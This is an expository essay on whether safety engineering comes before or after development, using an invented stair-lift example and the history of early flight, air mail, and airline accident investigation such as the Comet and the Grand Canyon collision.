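# Safety Before or After Development: Aviation and Other Hazardous Technologies

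## The question and the terms it needs

Safety engineering means finding out how a machine, substance or process can hurt people, and changing its design or the rules for its use so that it hurts fewer of them. Builders of dangerous technologies have done this at very different stages. Some did much of it on paper before anyone used the technology, some did it during private testing, and some did it only after customers had died. People cite the history of aircraft, steam boilers, X-rays, pesticides, medicines, nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA (the splicing of genetic material from one organism into another) when they argue about how to treat a newer technology. They cite aviation most often. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, has compared artificial intelligence with jet engines.

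Such arguments tend to depend on whether engineers worked out safety before or after development. That question has no single answer, even for one machine, because "development" can mean building the first working model, everything up to the first sale, or the decades of improvement that follow. "Safety" is also ambiguous, since a builder can take real precautions early on and still be far from a machine that other people can use without much danger.

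### Three moments

A technology's *first trial* is the first time the real hazard is present, usually with only the developers exposed to it. *Public use* is the stage at which customers and bystanders are also exposed. Safety work can take place before the first trial, between the first trial and public use, or after public use begins.

An invented example is a chair that climbs a staircase on a rail, driven by compressed air from a steel tank under the seat. The engineers know that compressed air can burst a tank. Before anyone rides the chair, they calculate how thick the steel must be, fit a valve that opens if the pressure climbs too high, and test the tank by filling it with water at well above its working pressure. Water under pressure stores little energy, so a weak tank would leak rather than explode as it would with air. The engineers run this test before the first trial because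 it doesn't involve the real hazard, compressed air.

Then an employee rides the chair. Over the next year the staff make a thousand trips. On one of them, the chair tips over on a curved staircase and breaks an engineer's wrist. The firm widens the carriage. An inspector checks the design against official safety requirements and approves it for sale, a step called *certification*. Six years after the first sale, a tank bursts in a damp house and kills the owner. Moisture had collected at the bottom of the tank and rusted the steel from the inside. The firm adds a drain, and the regulator orders yearly inspections.

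Whether safety came before or after development depends on the hazard and on what counts as development. Even the tank has no single answer, because the engineers dealt on paper with the risk of it bursting under too much pressure, but learned that rust could also make it burst only after someone died. The wider carriage came after the first trial but before public use, so one historian could say that safety came before development, another could say that it came after, and both would be right.

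Philosophers of technology sometimes draw only one distinction. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a group of papers on experiments and new technologies, reports that Schiaffonati's contribution separates control that relies on anticipation from control that begins once an artefact is already in society. This distinction is useful, but it groups the calculation of the tank wall with the broken wrist, even though the calculation hurt nobody. The person who broke a wrist, unlike the owner of the rusted tank, worked for the firm and presumably knew that the product was unproven.

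The stage between first trial and public use can also shrink to almost nothing. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky civilian technologies, reports that for a long time chemical producers faced few restrictions until the use of their products gave evidence of serious risk.

### Trial and error, and anticipation

The moments concern when people did the safety work. How they learned what needed doing is a separate matter.

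*Trial and error* means using a technology, observing the harm it does, and correcting the design or the rules. Morone and Woodhouse break it into five steps: establish a policy, observe its effects, try to correct the undesired ones, observe the new outcome, and correct again. If nobody notices the harm or can connect it with its cause, the trials continue without correction.

*Anticipation* means finding and guarding against a hazard before it has caused harm. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, this requires knowing what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. The builders of the stair chair knew enough about excess pressure to meet that standard, but too little about rust in damp houses.

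The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opened his book *Searching for Safety* (1988) by dividing risk management into two approaches, trial and error and "trial without error", a phrase he meant as a criticism. He had used the phrase nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* in which he summed up the rule he opposed as "No trials without guarantees against error". In the book he named David W. Pearce as someone who held such a view and wanted to keep technologies out of use until their makers had solved the problems those technologies would create.

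Trial without error is the strictest form of anticipation, and few builders have practised it. The chair's engineers guarded against the dangers they could foresee and then went ahead without guarantees. One can therefore object to demanding guarantees without objecting to calculating the thickness of a tank. Wildavsky argued that societies should rely much more on trial and error than they do, but in the letter he wrote that the choice was a matter of balance, and that a society could guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, that Wildavsky prefers anticipation where people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it.

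The two methods also overlap, because foresight in one industry can draw on accidents in another. Wildavsky observed that anticipating a risk depends on either experience or theory. The engineers who tested the chair's tank with water had very likely learned to do so because other people's tanks had burst.

Both trial and error and anticipation can happen before or after a technology enters public use. The firm learned by trial and error when the chair tipped over on the curved staircase, before any customer had sat in it. An inspector who finds a tank rusted half through and takes it out of service before it bursts is using anticipation, even after years of public use. Evidence that developers learned from accidents therefore does not establish that they released a technology and let the public find the faults.

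### Exposure and accident rate

A count of deaths is a poor measure of how dangerous a technology is, because it depends on the amount of use as well as the danger of each use. *Exposure* is the amount of use, measured in kilometres, hours or flights for aircraft and in rides for the stair chair. The *accident rate* is the number of accidents or deaths divided by the exposure over which they occurred.

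Suppose that riders of the stair chair sometimes fall to their deaths while getting on or off.

| Year of public use | Rides | Deaths | Deaths per million rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Tenth | 5,000,000 | 20 | 4 |

Ten times as many people died in the tenth year as in the first, but each ride was five times safer. At the first year's death rate, there would have been 100 deaths in the tenth. A newspaper could use the same two rows to report that deaths were rising, and the manufacturer could use them to report that its engineering had made rides safer.

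The choice of unit can mislead too. In this example, riders are in danger only when getting on and off. If the firm starts selling chairs for staircases twice as long, deaths per metre travelled will halve, although no rider is any safer. Comparing aircraft from different periods raises the same problem, since a long flight and a short one each include one take-off and one landing.

Deaths can rise while the accident rate falls for reasons other than more use. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counts accidents per million departures. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* shows that this rate fell from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.2 in 2025, and that the number of fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reports that deaths rose from 296 to 387. One crash,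 at Ahmedabad in India, accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths, so the rise came from the severity of a single accident. A count of deaths is needed alongside the accident rate, because the rate counts a crash with one death the same as a crash with 260.

### Feedback lag and containment

*Feedback lag* is the time from the start of use until people have noticed a harm, traced it to its cause and acted on it. In the rusting tank example, the lag would be nine years if the first tank burst in the sixth year, another year passed before anyone cut open other tanks and saw the pattern, and replacing the tanks took two more.

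When use and danger are both steady, the deaths caused by the lag can be estimated by multiplying the death rate by the yearly exposure and the length of the lag. A fault that kills one rider per million rides, in chairs that make five million rides a year, will kill five people if the firm takes one year to correct it and 45 if it takes nine. For slow diseases this estimate is too low, because people exposed during the lag continue to fall ill after the correction. When use of a technology is growing, the last years of the lag do the most harm because more people are using it by then.

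A long lag makes correction harder. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) discusses what David Collingridge called the control dilemma. The makers of a young technology can easily change it but do not know its social effects. By the time those effects are clear, society may have built so much around the technology that changing it is very hard. This can make trial and error difficult, because it requires people to know a technology's effects while they are still free to change it.

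*Containment* is a physical or biological barrier that limits the damage if prevention fails. The relief valve on the chair's tank makes a burst less likely. A steel jacket around the tank would not change the chance of a burst, but it would keep the fragments away from the rider. Containment is attractive because the builder does not have to foresee every cause of failure. A strong enough jacket would have protected the rider whether rust or excess pressure caused the burst. Morone and Woodhouse consider containment the ideal solution where builders can achieve it, but say they usually cannot. Farmers and factories use toxic chemicals in too many places to wall them all off, and no barrier can contain a change in the atmosphere.

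### Bounded harm and catastrophic potential

*Bounded harm* is harm that leaves society able to recover and correct the mistake. It need not be small. The harm to the owner of the rusted tank was total, but other people survived to open the other tanks, the firm could still change its design, and everyone else could stop using the chair.

*Catastrophic potential* is the possibility that one failure does harm too large or too lasting to correct. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) made a similar distinction between difficulties that people can overcome and those from which they could not recover. They held that reacting is enough for the first kind, while the second calls for anticipation. Wildavsky, the best-known advocate of trial and error, had therefore accepted this exception to it ten years before his book appeared.

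Catastrophic potential depends on how much harm a single failure could do, not on the total harm a technology causes each year. Morone and Woodhouse used yearly deaths to choose which threats to study, including those that might cause thousands and leaving out those that might cause tens or hundreds. Road traffic easily passes that threshold in any large country, but its harm is bounded because each crash leaves everyone else able to study it and rebuild the junction. A technology with no accidents on record can still have catastrophic potential, because the term refers to what could happen.

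A failure that would otherwise spread without limit does bounded harm if a barrier contains it. A long feedback lag can have the opposite effect. A product that harms each user slightly, irreversibly and without symptoms may reach most of a population before the first warning, so that the single decision to sell it is a failure that harms most of that population.

### What people did, and whether it was acceptable

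When and how the builders of a technology made it safe is a historical question that can be answered, though not always easily, from dates, test reports and accident records. A good safety record, for example, does not show that precautions produced it. Morone and Woodhouse, puzzled that the United States had escaped catastrophe from civilian technologies, listed other possible explanations: luck, harms that had yet to appear, and one-off reactions to particular dangers that yielded no general lessons.

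Whether the builders acted acceptably is a normative question, and a complete history would not settle it. Two people could agree on every date and every death in the stair chair's history and still judge the firm differently. One thinks it behaved well, because the chair gave thousands of people the use of their upper floors and no ordinary test would have revealed the rust. The other thinks it behaved badly, because the buyers never knew they were testing the tank, and a visiting grandchild had no say. They disagree about how much benefit can justify a death, and about whether it matters who gets the benefit and who dies.

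Short raised this point against Wildavsky, who adds up the benefits and harms of safety decisions across a whole society and pays little attention to how they fall on different people. Borrowing a phrase from Rayner and Cantor, Short thought "How fair is safe enough?" was a more important question than "How safe is safe enough?" The timing of precautions raises the same difficulty. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that how long a society may wait before acting on an uncertain danger is a political judgement that cannot be settled by science.

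Historical facts still bear on the verdict. One of van de Poel's conditions for introducing an untried technology is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about its risks and benefits. A historian can find out whether there was such a way in a given year. If the firm could have cut open a few old tanks for the price of one chair, the case against it is much stronger. But van de Poel derived the condition from the ethics of experiments on human beings, not from the history of technology, and a reader who rejects it will judge the same discovery about the tanks quite differently.

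Aircraft builders learned from crashes, but that history alone does not establish what builders of a newer technology may do. An argument from aviation therefore needs two more premises: that the learning was worth the harm to the people who suffered it, and that the harm from a failure of the newer technology would be limited, as it is in a crash.

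## Early flying: what the pioneers worked out first, and how many died

Two of the leading glider builders of the 1890s died in their own machines. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal lost control of his glider in 1896, fell and broke his neck. The English engineer Percy Pilcher died in 1899, after his glider collapsed in flight during a demonstration to members of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain. Both men balanced their gliders by swinging their bodies. A glider stays level only while its centre of gravity coincides with its centre of pressure, the point where the force of the air on the wings acts. Every gust moves the centre of pressure, so the pilot had to shift his weight to bring the two back together.

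In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, Wilbur Wright (1901) credited Lilienthal with seeing that balance was the first problem of flight, not the last. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides, but Wilbur and his brother Orville calculated that these totalled only about five hours in the air over five years, or nine seconds a glide. Wilbur thought that weak structures, rather than poor control, might have caused both deaths. The American engineer Octave Chanute had braced one of his gliders like a truss bridge, and nobody had an accident in it. Chanute could guard against structural failure because bridge builders already knew how to stiffen a light frame, but no industry had comparable knowledge of balance in the air.

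The harm from these deaths was limited, and other people carried on the work. The Wrights used Lilienthal's tables of air pressure on curved wings in their first designs, and Wilbur said his active interest in flight began with the news of Lilienthal's death.

### Control first, engine last

Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and he thought builders had largely solved the first two. He told engineers that a powered machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground some eight years earlier, but had failed because nobody could balance and steer it. The brothers therefore worked on control first and left the engine for last. This order also made flying safer. In *Letters from Wilbur Wright*, he explained that if a pilot had full control of a machine, a motor failure would lead to a slow descent and safe landing instead of a disastrous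 fall.

Learning to control a glider took practice, and Lilienthal had died practicing. Wilbur Wright (1900) wrote in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that his belief in flight might lead to his death. He objected that towing a glider with horses, as Pilcher had done, gave no guarantee that a pilot would avoid accidents for long enough to learn how to prevent them. He planned to hang his glider from a 150-foot tower by a rope and counterweight, which would at least break a fall. Chanute (1900) replied in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* that another experimenter had tried much the same thing from a 35-foot mast, and referred him to a paper on making first trials less dangerous, "A programme for safe experimenting".

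The brothers went instead to Kitty Hawk, a settlement on the coast of North Carolina with strong winds and soft sand. Wings need air moving over them at 15 or 20 miles an hour, and if the wind supplies all of that speed, the glider can stay still over the ground. Wilbur explained to his father, in a letter reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write*, that this made it safer to practise in a wind. The brothers hoped to tie the glider to a rope and practise for hours at a time, a short distance above the sand.

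The Wright brothers took on risk in stages. In 1900 they flew their glider as a kite, sometimes with a man aboard and sometimes empty, with cords running from its controls to the ground. When they first took it to a hill to glide, the wind was blowing at 25 miles an hour, and they did not try because they had no experience. The next day the wind dropped to 14 miles an hour and they made about a dozen glides, usually only three or four feet above the sand, according to the National Park Service. They landed at more than 20 miles an hour without injury.

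The pilot steered up and down with a small surface in front of the wings. To keep the glider level from side to side, he twisted the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. Wilbur had seen buzzards right themselves this way. The technique, which became known as wing warping, worked much better than shifting the pilot's weight.

The brothers' new glider of 1901 had twice the wing area of Lilienthal's, and at first they could barely control it. On one glide it climbed until it had lost nearly all its speed. Lilienthal's machine had tended to dive headfirst from this position, but the new glider's front surface let the pilot bring it down flat. To find the fault, the brothers took off the upper wing and flew it as a kite, with nobody aboard. In a strong wind it pulled downwards, which showed that the centre of pressure moved towards the back of the wing at small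 angles. They had designed the controls assuming it would keep moving forwards. They flattened the curve of the wings, and the controls worked again.

The 1901 glider also had only about a third of the lift the Wrights had calculated from Lilienthal's tables. Back in Ohio, they began measuring the pressure on model wings themselves and built a wind tunnel, a box through which a fan blows air. Wilbur told the engineers that one of Lilienthal's figures was nearly 50 per cent too high. The brothers used the corrected data to build a much better glider in 1902. They then spent months calculating the shape of propellers and built their own engine for the powered machine of 1903, according to *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress account.

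They also took risks. Chanute, introducing Wilbur's lecture, called them bold for using wings much larger than anyone had thought safe. Wilbur compared flying to riding a difficult horse. He said it is safer to sit on a fence and watch, but anyone who really wishes to learn "must mount a machine and become acquainted with its tricks by actual trial". The safest part of their plan was to practise without forward motion, but Wilbur Wright (1903), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, reported that all their plans for this had failed for lack of suitable winds. They had to learn mostly in free glides.

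### Were the Wrights a model of careful development?

Samuel Langley, an American scientist, started earlier than the Wrights and had more money, but he worked on power before control. As a sensible precaution, he launched his machine over water, and his last attempt ended in the Potomac River. Wilbur Wright (1905), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, found it strange that the problems that troubled Langley most had hardly bothered the brothers. He added that their own troubles might seem just as ridiculous to Langley. Comparing two teams cannot prove that the order of work explains their different results, but the comparison fits Wilbur's explanation of why earlier powered machines had failed.

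Jason Crawford draws this contrast in *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, a Roots of Progress essay that presents the Wrights as one role model for building risk management into the development of a technology. He thinks they had to build and test because no theory was good enough for them to reason their way to safety. He admires them for flying low, over sand, and for solving the problem of control before adding an engine. The letters and the lecture support him on all of this. Crawford calls the danger they faced a catastrophic risk, meaning that they might die in a crash. Such a death would still have been a bounded harm, so the Wrights are an example of how to take a bounded risk carefully. He does not claim that their approach transfers directly to other fields, such as AI.

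Crawford also acknowledges that the brothers could not make flying perfectly safe. On 17 September 1908, at Fort Myer in Virginia, Orville took Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge up in a demonstration for the US Army. A propeller broke and the aeroplane hit the ground nose first. Selfridge died that evening, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane crash, and Orville spent almost two months in hospital, according to Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge*.

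This crash shows a limit of the Wrights' method. Years of gliding had taught them about balance, but could not teach them about propeller failure. Wilbur had expected that a pilot with good control could survive a motor failure, yet Orville, one of the most experienced pilots alive, could not save this aeroplane when a propeller failed. Crawford's reading therefore holds up well for the years before the first powered flight, but it is less useful for the period that followed, when other people began to fly and the brothers could no longer choose the pilot, the height or the weather.

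### Counting the dead, 1908 to 1914

The New York Times' *Aviation Victims Now Number 100* (1911) lists deaths in aeroplane accidents up to 14 October 1911.

| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1908 | 1 |
| 1909 | 4 |
| 1910 | 32 |
| 1911, to 14 October | 63 |

Three of the first fourteen people on the list died in Wright biplanes, and a fourth died in a machine he modelled on one. The Wrights' care during development had not produced an aeroplane that other people could fly safely.

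Many more people were flying by 1911. The newspaper remarked that only the fittest had dared to fly in the early days, but that great numbers of amateurs now did. One of them, Charles Clarke, had no licence and died in a borrowed monoplane with a more powerful engine than he was used to. Jeering spectators at a fair in Kansas goaded J. J. Frisbie into taking up a biplane that had been in an accident the day before, and he died when it tipped over in a turn.

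The British pilot Claude Grahame-White thought this change explained many of the deaths. In a passage in *Accidents and their Cause*, a chapter of Claxton's *The Mastery of the Air*, he argued that the first pilots had been through the drudgery and danger of pioneering and were extremely careful, while the next group simply got into a ready-made machine and flew. But he was one of the pioneers he praised, and his comparison leaves out Lilienthal and Pilcher.

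Some deaths came from faulty designs rather than careless flying. The French pilot Léon Delagrange died in January 1910 when the wings of his Blériot monoplane folded in a steep turn. Hubert Le Blon died in another Blériot that April, after what Smithsonian magazine describes as the same type of failure. Blériot's company took another two years to modify the wing. Spectators had watched Delagrange's wings break, so the delay was not due to a failure to notice the harm. But builders had little help in tracing causes, and the first published investigation of an aeroplane accident did not appear until 1912.

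Some of the dead were bystanders. The hundred names include Maurice Berteaux, the French Minister of War, whom an aeroplane hit at the start of a race in May 1911. In a note below the list, the newspaper added four other bystanders, including a man in Missouri hit by a biplane that high-school boys had built.

By the spring of 1914 the count had more than quadrupled. *Death Levies Heavy Toll*, a newspaper dispatch from Washington, reported that 462 aviators had died since Selfridge. The dispatch is dated 6 April without a year, but the three Turkish deaths it counts in the previous three months match three from February and March 1914 in Early Aviators' *Aircraft Deaths*, a list compiled by Dave Lam.

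Lam's list has more than 1,000 names, though it runs only to August 1914. It includes passengers and people on the ground. Some entries may be duplicates, because newspapers spelled names in several ways, some gave the date of the crash and others the date of death, and Russian reports followed a different calendar. Newspapers probably also missed many deaths.

Newspapers sometimes reported deaths that had not happened. European publications repeatedly listed Walter Brookins, an early Wright pilot who lived to be 63, among the dead. The New York Times included a Walter Archer, who had supposedly died in Colorado in December 1910, but Lam cites two magazines of the time that reported there was no such person or crash. The Times also included an Italian named Rossi, whom Smithsonian magazine leaves out for lack of evidence. Removing Archer and Rossi would reduce the totals for 1909 and 1910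 by one each, which hardly affects the trend.

### The accident rate in France

The amount of flying was rising along with the deaths. In March 1912 a New Zealand newspaper, the *Dominion*, printed the French Aero Club's figures for both under the heading *Dangers of Aviation*. The club reported that pilots in France flew for 30,000 hours in 1911, covered 2.6 million kilometres across country, and suffered one death for every 100,000 kilometres. These figures imply 26 deaths, or one for about every 1,150 hours of flying.

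The distance flown was probably 2.6 million kilometres. The digitised article appears to say 2.0 million, but it also shows 62,000 miles as "02,000", so the scan probably misread a six as a zero. The New York Times list supports the higher figure. It includes about 22 people who died in France between January and mid-October 1911, already more than the 20 deaths that 2.0 million kilometres would imply. At that pace, about 28 people would have died by the end of the year, or one for every 1,070 hours of flying.

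The estimate of 1,150 hours also assumes that the hours and the kilometres cover the same flying. Dividing the kilometres by the hours gives an average speed of 87 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for the aircraft of 1911. If many of the hours were spent training around airfields, the cross-country flights must have been faster, which is less likely. Another of the club's ratios, one death for every 12,000 passengers, cannot be right as printed. With 26 deaths, it would mean 312,000 passengers in 30,000 hours, or about ten an hour, but the aircraft rarely carried more than one passenger.

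The club reported 8,300 hours and half a million kilometres of flying for 1910, and nine people on the New York Times list died in France that year.

| France | Deaths | Hours per death | Kilometres per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 9 | 920 | 56,000 |
| 1911 | 26 | 1,150 | 100,000 |

Deaths nearly tripled, but flying became safer. The distance flown per death rose by about 80 per cent and the hours flown per death by only 25 per cent. The gains differ because the average speed rose from 60 to 87 kilometres an hour. There were only nine deaths in the first year, so the 25 per cent gain could be due to chance.

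For 1912, *Accidents and their Cause* gives the club's figure as one fatal accident for every 92,000 miles, or 148,000 kilometres. This counts accidents, not deaths, and some accidents killed two people. The New York Times had found seven such accidents among its hundred deaths. If the proportion was the same in France in 1912, there was one death for every 138,000 kilometres, a further improvement of more than a third.

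Flying was still extremely dangerous. At the 1911 rate, a pilot who flew 100 hours a year had about one chance in twelve of dying each year. John Ledeboer, a writer on flying machines quoted in the *Dominion*, thought that experience was removing the causes of accidents, which he listed as inexperienced pilots, weak structures and imperfect design. He argued that builders could have gained the necessary experience only in flight. But he also wrote that control wires and levers often failed, and that builders should have had no difficulty making them strong enough. If he was right, calculation could have prevented some of the deaths.

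### The US Air Mail, 1918 to 1927

Mail pilots had to fly to a timetable, often in bad weather. The US Post Office Department flew the mail with its own pilots from August 1918 until the end of August 1927, when private contractors took over the last routes. Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America* reports that 32 of roughly 230 pilots died. It also says that six died in the first week, but the first death on the service's roster came seven months after flights began. The US Postal Service, the department's successor, gives 32 deaths in *Airmail pilots faced dangerous conditions* (2016), 34 out of about 200 pilots in *Airmail history in pictures*, and 35 for the years up to 1926 on a third page.

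The death counts differ mostly in whom they include. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* names 43 people, of whom 34 were pilots and the rest mostly mechanics and helpers. Excluding two pilots who died as passengers gives 32, and also excluding William Blanchfield, who crashed on an unauthorised flight over a colleague's funeral, gives 31. The figure of 35 does not fit this roster, which lists only 33 pilots who died by the end of 1926.

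On any of these counts, about one pilot in six or seven died. That rate understates the danger of a long career, because many pilots stayed only a few weeks. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* (2023) shows that John Charlton died five days after joining. The pilots knew the work was dangerous, and one survivor recalled that people thought of them as "a suicide club".

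Nine of the 34 pilots died in accidents linked in the roster to fog, snow or poor visibility. Eighteen of the deaths involved fire, which began in the air in four cases and after a crash in fourteen. The aircraft contributed to the deaths. The main type, the DH-4, was a surplus warplane that stalled dangerously, landed fast and had landing gear too frail for rough fields, according to Air & Space magazine's *Crash Course*. Its pilot sat between the engine and 500 pounds of mail, and Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* reports that the planes became known as "flying coffins". In 1919 the department moved the cockpit further back. It also bought an all-metal aircraft, the Junkers JL-6, but withdrew it after seven people died in three accidents between September 1920 and February 1921.

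The accident rate fell steeply after that winter. The figures below include everyone who died, not only pilots.

| Period | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to spring 1921 | 1.3 million | 19 | 69,000 |
| July 1921 to July 1922 | over 1 million | 0 | |
| 1925 | 2.5 million | 1 | 2.5 million |

One death per 69,000 miles is one per 111,000 kilometres, close to the French rate for 1911. The mail pilots had aircraft with ten more years of development but were no safer per kilometre than the French pilots, probably because they flew in conditions that would have kept the French on the ground. Time reported that nearly a third of the trips up to the end of 1922 went through rain, snow, hail or fog.

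In the next period, the air mail went a year without a fatality. *Air Mail Completes Year Without a Single Fatality* (1922) also reports that pilots completed 92.5 per cent of their trips that year, up from 83 per cent, so they had not become safer by staying on the ground in bad weather. The department had withdrawn the JL-6 by then. Hays (1955), then Postmaster General, recalled in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* that the department had also cut almost every auxiliary route during 1921 to concentrate on making the coast-to-coast route safe.

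Better lighting cannot explain that year without a death, because regular night service came later. The writer Christopher Klein notes that in the first years pilots flew without lights, parachutes, navigational equipment or radio communications. When Jack Knight flew the mail overnight in February 1921 to show that it could be done, workers at Iowa City lit barrels of gasoline to mark the landing field.

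By 1925 the department had lit airfields and beacons along part of the route, and a third of its miles were flown at night. It had only one fatal accident that year, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. Lighting allowed pilots to do more dangerous flying without more deaths, but radio, aircraft and pilots' experience were improving over the same years, and their contributions cannot be separated in the totals. The roster lists one death in each of 1925, 1926 and 1927, so 1925 was not a single lucky year. In the last of these accidents, in April 1927, snow and sleet built up on John Milatzo's aircraft, and it crashed and burned when he tried to land in the dark.

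## How airline accidents were turned into safety rules

The US Post Office owned its mail planes, employed the pilots and kept the accident records, so it could act directly on what it learned. Once private airlines were carrying passengers, several organisations had to act in turn. Investigators find the cause of an accident from evidence such as wreckage, witness accounts and, in later years, recordings. A regulator or manufacturer then changes a design or procedure, airlines adopt the change across their fleets, and accidents of that kind become rarer.

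This is trial and error, and its feedback lag is the total delay across all the steps. Passengers remain exposed to a fault until every aircraft has the fix.

### Brooklands and the first public inquiries

On 13 May 1912 the British pilot E. V. B. Fisher and his passenger, Victor Mason, died at Brooklands, an airfield in Surrey, when their monoplane fell out of a left-hand turn and caught fire. The Royal Aero Club, which issued pilots' certificates, formed a committee to find out why the plane fell. The committee met three times and heard from two pilots who had seen the crash, the aircraft's designer and a representative of the engine's maker. It also considered a doctor's report. Historic Wings (2013) reprints the committee's report in full.

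The committee then ruled out several explanations. It found no sign that any part of the aircraft had broken. The engine was still running when the aircraft hit the ground, and the fire started afterwards. Fisher had hurt his shoulder in April, but the injury had not affected his control. The committee concluded that the cause was "the aviator himself", who had turned while flying with his tail too low.

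That verdict gave builders nothing to change. But the committee also thought Fisher had probably been thrown forward onto the control that lowered the nose, and that he might have recovered if he had worn a strap. A strap would help any pilot who made the same mistake, but the club was a private body and could not order builders to fit one.

The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce this kind of power. The department could now license pilots, certify aircraft and set traffic rules. The Act also required it to investigate accidents and publish their causes, but in practice officials kept their findings secret. This changed after the football coach Knute Rockne died in an airliner crash in 1931. According to Flight Safety Australia's *100 things that make safer skies*, public outrage led the department to announce that a wing spar had broken, and distrust of wooden airliners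 hastened the move to metal ones. The magazine describes this as the first published accident investigation, but the Brooklands investigation was published earlier. Congress later barred litigants from using investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits, which gave witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

### The Comet

In 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had just left Rome broke up and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets. With little wreckage to examine, engineers listed everything that might have gone wrong and made dozens of modifications. BOAC resumed Comet passenger flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. The engineers had not known what caused the first crash, and their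 modifications did not fix it.

The government then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly and gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a research centre at Farnborough. Both aircraft had broken up while climbing, when the difference in air pressure between the inside and outside of the cabin was increasing. This difference stretches the cabin walls slightly on every flight. Repeated stretching can crack metal that would easily bear the same load once, a process called fatigue.

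To test for fatigue, the engineers took a Comet that had made about 1,230 flights and built a water tank around its fuselage, with the wings sticking out through the sides. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin until the pressure inside was 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside, as it would be at cruising height. Hydraulic jacks bent the wings to imitate the loads of flight. The engineers then let the pressure fall and repeated the cycle, which put the aircraft through the stresses of a whole flight in minutes.

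The investigators pressurized the cabin with water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. In late June, after about 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split open from the corner of a window-like opening in its side. Measurements showed the stress at such corners was much higher than de Havilland had calculated.

The test aircraft had lasted about 3,060 real and simulated flights, while the two lost Comets had made only 1,290 and 900. Fatigue could still explain the losses, because apparently identical metal parts can differ several-fold in how long they last. But the tank test showed only that a Comet cabin could fail in this way. Stronger evidence came from the wreckage of the first aircraft, which the Royal Navy was recovering from the sea. A piece of the cabin roof had a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening for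 a radio aerial.

In 1953 De Havilland's engineers had tested a section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue. It went through more than 16,000 pressure cycles before it failed, many more than an airliner would make in years of service. But the engineers had already loaded the same section to about twice its normal pressure to prove the cabin's strength. That overload stretched the metal at the window corners and left it compressed when the pressure fell, which delayed cracking. The Comets that carried passengers had never been loaded so heavily, so the test greatly overstated how long they would last.

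Other manufacturers gained most from the inquiry. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (Cosgrove 1994), an account by a Boeing engineer, reports that the designers of the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 learned from the Comet and made their aircraft fail-safe. In a fail-safe structure, if one part breaks, others can carry the load long enough for inspectors to find the damage. By the time de Havilland had corrected the Comet, these American jets were winning most of the sales.

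Fatigue caused another accident in 1988, when an 18-foot length of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, far more than its designers had expected. The airline's inspectors had missed the damage. Until then, Cosgrove explains, the industry had assumed that an aircraft could fly indefinitely with proper inspection. After the accident, manufacturers, airlines and regulators began to favour replacing some parts at set intervals. They could hardly have learned this from accidents much sooner, because few jets had been old enough.

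### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a United DC-7 and a TWA Super Constellation collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board the two airliners. Neither aircraft had a mechanical fault. They were flying outside the routes that controllers supervised, so the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A controller knew that both crews expected to cross the same line at the same altitude in the same minute, but the rules did not require him to warn them. Investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but could not establish why, because nobody had survived and neither aircraft carried a flight recorder.

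One manufacturer could strengthen the Comet's cabin, but no airline could prevent collisions alone. That required radar, more controllers and a single authority over the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. Congress provided money for equipment, but authority remained divided. In April and May 1958, two more airliners collided with military jets, and 61 people died. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave it power over civil and military traffic.

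Even then, the remedy took time. In December 1960, two airliners under controllers' direction collided over New York, killing 134 people.

### Learning from events that killed nobody

Investigators of the Comet and Grand Canyon accidents had to work from wreckage. From 1958, US rules required high-flying airliners to log their height, speed and heading on a recorder in a strong case, and in the 1960s regulators also required recorders for the pilots' voices. The recorders made causes easier to find, but investigations still began only after a crash.

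A crash in 1974 showed how much airlines could learn from near misses. On 1 December a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

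The FAA started a confidential reporting program for the whole industry in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over handling the reports the following year. NASA removes names before it shares the findings, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

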